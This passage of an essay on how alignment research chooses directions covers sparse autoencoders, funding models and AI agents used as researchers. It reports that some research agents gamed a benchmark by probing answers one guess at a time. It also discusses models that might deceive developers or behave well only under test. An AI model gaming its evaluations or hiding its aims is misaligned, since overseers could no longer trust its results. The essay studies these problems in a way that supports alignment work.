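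Suppose a model stores three concepts in two numbers: French as (1, 0), law as (−0.5, 0.87) and music as (−0.5, −0.87). A French legal text might produce 0.8 × French + 0.6 × law, or (0.5, 0.52). Neither number alone shows that the text is French or about law. A good autoencoder would recover roughly 0.8 for French, 0.6 for law and 0 for music. Researchers hoped that the same method would reveal features connected with deception or other dangerous behaviour.

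In autumn 2023, a small group that included independent researchers published one of the first papers to apply sparse autoencoders to language models, and Anthropic's interpretability team published another within weeks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind trained large sparse autoencoders in 2024.

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on autoencoders and announced that it would give them lower priority. In one test, a much simpler detector was better than one built on an autoencoder at recognising unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests. Later that year, according to Transformer, the company also pulled back from some of its other work on mechanistic interpretability.

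Other groups did not abandon the tool. Arb Research lists 44 outputs on sparse coding between December 2024 and November 2025, compared with 33 for the larger field of reverse engineering. Some of the 44 appeared before Google DeepMind's announcement, and other projects must already have been under way, so the total does not show how many people chose the topic after hearing the bad news. But the papers do show what kinds of work people were doing:

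- Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features, which casts doubt on whether the features are really the model's own concepts.
- Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov found that the tool works well for steering a model's behaviour if researchers select the right features.
- Paulo, Belrose and Stepan Shabalin found that a related tool, the transcoder, produces features that are easier to interpret.

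Lee Sharkey, who had co-written the outsiders' paper in 2023, moved further away by working with Dan Braun and Lucius Bushnaq to break down a network's weights, the fixed numbers it learns in training, instead of the activity a particular text produces in the network.

Most of this is extractor behaviour. Each paper tried something new but close to a widely known method. Sharkey's change of direction is nearer to what a maverick or an explorer would do. Google DeepMind's team fits none of the types well, because it left a crowded area after its own tests went badly, while many outsiders were still working there.

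In the landscape models, a researcher can learn exactly how good an approach is from a colleague's report. But researchers could reasonably disagree about Google DeepMind's negative results, because it had tested particular uses of particular autoencoders, and a better version or a different use might still succeed. Some people may also have stayed with autoencoders because of funding. A salaried team can change topic without losing its income, while someone who has just spent a fellowship learning one method may need it to win the next grant.

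### Does the field drift towards easy problems?

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024) that the field is looking in the wrong place. He compares most alignment researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

Wentworth's main explanation is selection. In his example, two newcomers, Alice and Bob, each get a short grant. Alice studies how to find out what an AI system knows even if its answers are misleading. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and she leaves for policy work. Bob studies debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a human judge them. He produces small, tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him, even though nobody can easily measure whether his work makes a catastrophe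 less likely.

To illustrate how strong this effect could be, suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 newcomers arrive each year and split equally between hard and easy problems. If 10% of the people on hard problems stay each year, compared with 80% of those on easy ones, the two groups eventually settle at 50 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 56 people and 50 ÷ 0.2 = 250 people. Only 18% of the field then works on hard problems, although half of all newcomers choose them. Similarly, in O'Connor's simulation of competing labs, one type of lab can take over without any lab changing its strategy.

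Wentworth adds that selection affects companies too, because a chief executive who wants to build advanced AI quickly will tend to favour safety researchers whose theories make that seem acceptable. Even without such pressure, newcomers may see the hardest part of a problem, not know how to start, and turn to something easier that they can justify afterwards. Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical ability of a postdoctoral physicist and giving them a community largely separate from the existing field.

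The selection argument is plausible, but as Wentworth acknowledges, it does not show that the easy problems are the wrong ones. One later reviewer of the essay argued that much of the supposed searching under streetlights is sensible, because researchers should consider where they can make progress. The reviewer also said Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS participants, pointed out that theoretical work was still growing, and cited a remark by OpenAI researcher Leo Gao that most work in many fields is poor and a few people do good work anyway. Another reviewer found the account of selection and avoidance insightful, but thought that people can do excellent alignment research by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the hardest problem.

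Some researchers defend working on what is easiest to study. Two of the experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* thought the field should concentrate on systems like today's language models, even if the first human-level AI turns out to be different, because nobody can experiment on a system that doesn't exist yet.

How much that work will help later depends on how closely future systems resemble present ones. The case for iterative alignment, as Arb Research summarizes it, assumes that progress is generally smooth and that models are unlikely to deceive their developers without earlier warning signs. If both are true, improving each generation of models is like climbing one of Weisberg and Muldoon's smooth hills, where every step up brings the summit closer. If a much more capable system can behave well during tests and then act differently, today's successes may be a local peak.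 Wentworth's critics and supporters cannot settle this by counting papers, because a paper can report success on current models whichever side is right.

Even if Wentworth is right, a shortage of mavericks would not fully explain the field's problem, because the untried problems that mavericks look for can be easy. Emergent misalignment was a new topic in early 2025, and researchers got results quickly. A maverick would have been happy to work on it, while Wentworth's ideal researcher might have gone back to a hard question that theorists had been stuck on for ten years.

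## Which lessons from the models carry over to alignment research?

The models give some support to funding several alignment agendas and to publishing failed attempts. Their conclusions about who should receive grants carry over less well, because the models assume that people can recognise a good result once the research is done. Alignment researchers may be unable to tell whether a method that works today will work on a much more capable system.

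No published study appears to apply an epistemic landscape model to alignment research, so these lessons are arguments by analogy. The closest work may be a simulation of AI-driven science in general by Fazelpour and colleagues. The simulated scientists can ask an AI tool for advice on the computational part of a problem instead of copying a colleague or experimenting alone. However, they always know how good their current solution is, while alignment researchers often don't know this about their own work.

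### Four pieces of advice

| Advice | Result behind it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Support several agendas | Thoma's mix of explorers and extractors found more than either type alone | Researchers know about work unlike their own and can move towards it |
| Reserve some grants for unfamiliar work | Avin's triage beat peer review | Reviewers can't judge unfamiliar proposals in advance but can judge the results |
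| Give independents steady baseline support | Sakamoto's equal shares beat a lottery in fields that few outsiders join | Researchers without money leave, and small grants pay for useful work |
| Publish failed attempts | Weisberg and Muldoon's mavericks avoid approaches that others have visited | Researchers can see every attempt, and the reports are accurate |

The first piece of advice goes slightly beyond its source, because Thoma mixed ways of searching, not research agendas. All four results also come from models in which scientists learn exactly what a project was worth when they finish it.

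### Work that outsiders cannot do or see

In the landscape models, anyone can try any approach within reach, but some alignment experiments are possible only inside the company that owns the model. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an AI agent trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The best of more than 50 attempts scored 65% on a test covering ten kinds of misbehaviour, compared with 72% for the released model. An independent researcher could not have run this experiment, however large their grant, because the early version is not public. Supporting several agendas may therefore require giving researchers access to models as well as funding them.

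Company researchers can read everything independents publish but don't have to release all their own work. Transformer reports that in about 2022, companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind began restricting what their staff could publish. A former OpenAI researcher said the company set a much lower bar for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides.

This secrecy is a bigger problem for mavericks than for followers, who mainly need to hear about successes. Mavericks need to hear about every attempt, because otherwise they may spend a year on an approach that a company has quietly abandoned.

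Publishing failures would help, as long as the reports explain what went wrong. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe a training method that did well on small models. On Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's training systems, it gained only half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect their test was at fault, because they had tried only one simple way of drawing out what the model knew.

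Details of how a failed alignment method was tested help other researchers judge what is still worth trying. In Weisberg and Muldoon's 2009 model, a single visit reveals an approach's value, so researchers only need to know that somebody has been there. In alignment, a bare report of failure could put everyone off a good method that somebody had tested badly.

### Can researchers tell how good a method is?

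Nobody can safely release a highly capable system to find out whether it causes serious harm. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that researchers must therefore rely on proxies, such as honesty tests, measurements of a model's internal activity, and experiments on weaker models. They then have to judge how much they can infer from these results about the system they care about, and people are systematically bad at such judgements. Choosing which research directions to pursue is another judgement of this kind.

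Researchers in other sciences also make bad judgements, but they can usually correct them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led physicists to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues worry that alignment researchers might discover a comparable mistake only after somebody has released a dangerous system.

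An Anthropic researcher makes a related argument in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. People can still understand what today's models do and recognise misbehaviour, so they can correct it and test again. The misbehaviour they have caught has also been fairly easy to spot, because models often wrote their bad intentions into their reasoning. Success in these cases is weak evidence that people could correct a system that hides its aims well or acts in ways they cannot follow.

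The problem affects some alignment research more than others. Joe Carlsmith thinks that much experimental alignment work looks like normal science, but that other kinds of alignment research may be especially hard to evaluate (*Can we safely automate alignment research*).

Jan Leike, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, is more optimistic about the evidence from present models. In *Alignment is not solved*, he describes a test in which one AI system puts a model in tempting situations and another scores its behaviour. On this test, Anthropic's models improved greatly between May and November 2025. Fairly simple additions to their training almost eliminated one serious kind of misbehaviour. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) also reports that more capable models have been better aligned on several measures, though not by enough to match the higher stakes.

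Leike adds that people need to build a trustworthy AI researcher about as good as they are, rather than align a superintelligence directly. They can still check this researcher's work, and it can then help with the next step. But he accepts that alignment is still in "easy mode", and that his team has made little progress on training models for tasks that are hard to judge. His evidence is therefore a better guide to the next generation of models than to systems far beyond it.

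One partial remedy is to build "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to have a known fault. Because the researchers put the fault there, they can check whether a method finds or removes it. The result is useful only if faults that arise by themselves resemble the planted ones.

Researchers also disagree about what they should be measuring, so no single map of significance would satisfy all of them. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) compares three concepts of alignment and argues that work which helps under one can do harm under another. A funder who supports several agendas may therefore pay for work that other grantees consider harmful.

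### How a misleading test changes the ranking

Misjudged significance can change which kind of researcher does better. In an invented example, researchers want to detect lies told by a future system. Their current method is worth 0.3, and there are three alternatives:

| Method | Has anyone tried it? | Score on today's models | True value on the future system |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
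| Q | No | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| R | No | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Q works well on today's models because they lie clumsily, but it would miss a model that lied carefully. Suppose a follower adopts the best published method, while a maverick tests both untried methods and keeps the better one.

If researchers could see the true values, the follower would choose P, worth 0.5, and the maverick would choose R, worth 0.8. If they can see only the scores on today's models, the follower still chooses P, but the maverick chooses Q, worth 0.1. The maverick now does worse than the follower, although the true values haven't changed.

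If P were the misleading method, the follower would be misled instead. Mixing mavericks and followers would not protect them either, because a follower who read the maverick's report would also adopt Q.

Random errors in the scores would do less damage than the systematic error in the example, where the ranking reverses because the test favours the wrong method. Luck has probably raised the score of the method at the top of a long list, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge about the best of their roughly 150 methods, but that method may still be the best choice.

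### How alignment funders choose projects

Alignment funders rely mainly on expert judgement. Britain's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which has £27 million for research grants. In the first round, the institute received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and has announced the first 60 grantees. The first stage is an eligibility check and an expression of interest, according to the UK government's guide for applicants, *The Alignment Project*. Shortlisted applicants can then work with a sponsor to refine their proposals.

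A sponsor could help an applicant explain a strange idea or steer them towards a more familiar one, but roughly seven in eight applications never reached that stage.

OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the money. It says its contribution pays for more of the projects experts have already vetted and does not create a new selection process. Its contribution will therefore widen the range of research only if those extra projects differ from the ones that would have won funding anyway.

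Coefficient Giving, the field's largest donor, takes a more active approach. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, it expects to give AI projects about $1 billion from its main funding partner in 2026. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes a placement for trainees with a Coefficient Giving mentor. Their tasks include assessing whether possible projects are important, neglected and tractable, interviewing outside experts, and pitching neglected work to potential grantees.

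Grantmakers who look for neglected work do almost the opposite of the peer reviewers in Avin's model, who reject whatever is unfamiliar. However, *What's wrong with grantmaking?* points out that grantmakers with an idea for a project tend to look for people in their own networks. A neglected topic may then go to somebody who thinks much as the grantmaker does.

Neither funder appears to draw lots. Avin's triage requires that reviewers have trouble judging unfamiliar proposals but can judge the results. Alignment reviewers have trouble judging such proposals, but often they may have as much trouble judging the results. A lottery would still spread money over more approaches, but the funder might never learn which winners to support again. Reserved grants make more sense for unfamiliar projects whose success can be tested, for example by whether they find a planted fault.

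Steady baseline support suits alignment research somewhat better. Many newcomers learn from established mentors, so when someone leaves for lack of money, their replacement may well have more familiar ideas. The Alignment Project does not offer this continuity, since UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* says a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely.

Small grants can also pay for more research than they used to. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an AI research agent at about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, plus computing for their experiments.

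The harder problem is deciding who should receive the support. A government can give baseline funding to universities, which decide whom to employ, but independent researchers have no employer to vouch for them. Someone would have to check who is doing serious research, and 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* reports that a shortage of staff already limits how much major funders give. A light check followed by several years of support would at least take less staff time than a new competition every year.

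### AI agents as alignment researchers

AI agents make it much cheaper to try an approach. Wen and colleagues gave nine agents a problem that stands in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. The task was to train a strong model using only the imperfect answers of a weaker one. The score was:

performance gap recovered = (trained strong model − weak model) ÷ (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model)

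Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

The agents progressed faster and further when each began with a different research direction. Agents without assigned directions soon converged on a few, such as training the strong model on its own answers. All the agents ran on the same language model, so this result is evidence for the value of epistemic coordination rather than cognitive diversity. The result comes from only one team of nine agents in each condition.

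Chen and colleagues' main experiments give less support for variety. Their agents trained small models to avoid ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Trying a wider range of methods was not associated with higher scores, and giving five agents different directions suggested by human researchers did not help. One possible reason is that these failures already have a large literature, so the agents could start with a good method and refine it.

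They also had a judge reject any method that was not novel enough, which made the agents more like mavericks. In a separate test of the models' behaviour, the resulting method did much better against power-seeking but worse against sycophancy.

Sharing results seemed to help. The agents working on sycophancy closed 23.3% of the gap to a perfect score when they could read one another's findings, and 17.1% when they could not. Chen and colleagues ran each version only once, so the difference may be due to chance. Wen and colleagues note that agents record every dead end by default, which makes failures easier to share.

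The results are still difficult to judge. Some of Wen and colleagues' agents worked out the correct answers to test questions by changing one guess at a time and watching the score. The researchers conclude that designing good tests is replacing having and testing ideas as the main bottleneck. Anthropic likewise calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging".

Agents have done less well on questions that don't come with a score. In the case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents ran real experiments using hundreds of hours of computing time but did not substantively answer the research questions. In trial runs, the agents had often settled on an approach too quickly, so the organisers told them to explore for a minimum amount of time.

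Many easily produced results can also give false confidence if they share a weakness. Bowkis and colleagues warn that agents built from the same model and training data may make the same mistakes. Suppose ten papers all conclude that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. That chance rises to 20% if all ten depend on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, and all are wrong when it is false.

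This gives funders a reason to support several agendas even when nobody can tell which is best. But the agendas have to rest on different assumptions and use different tests. Ten teams using copies of the same agent and the same benchmark may provide little more evidence than one team.
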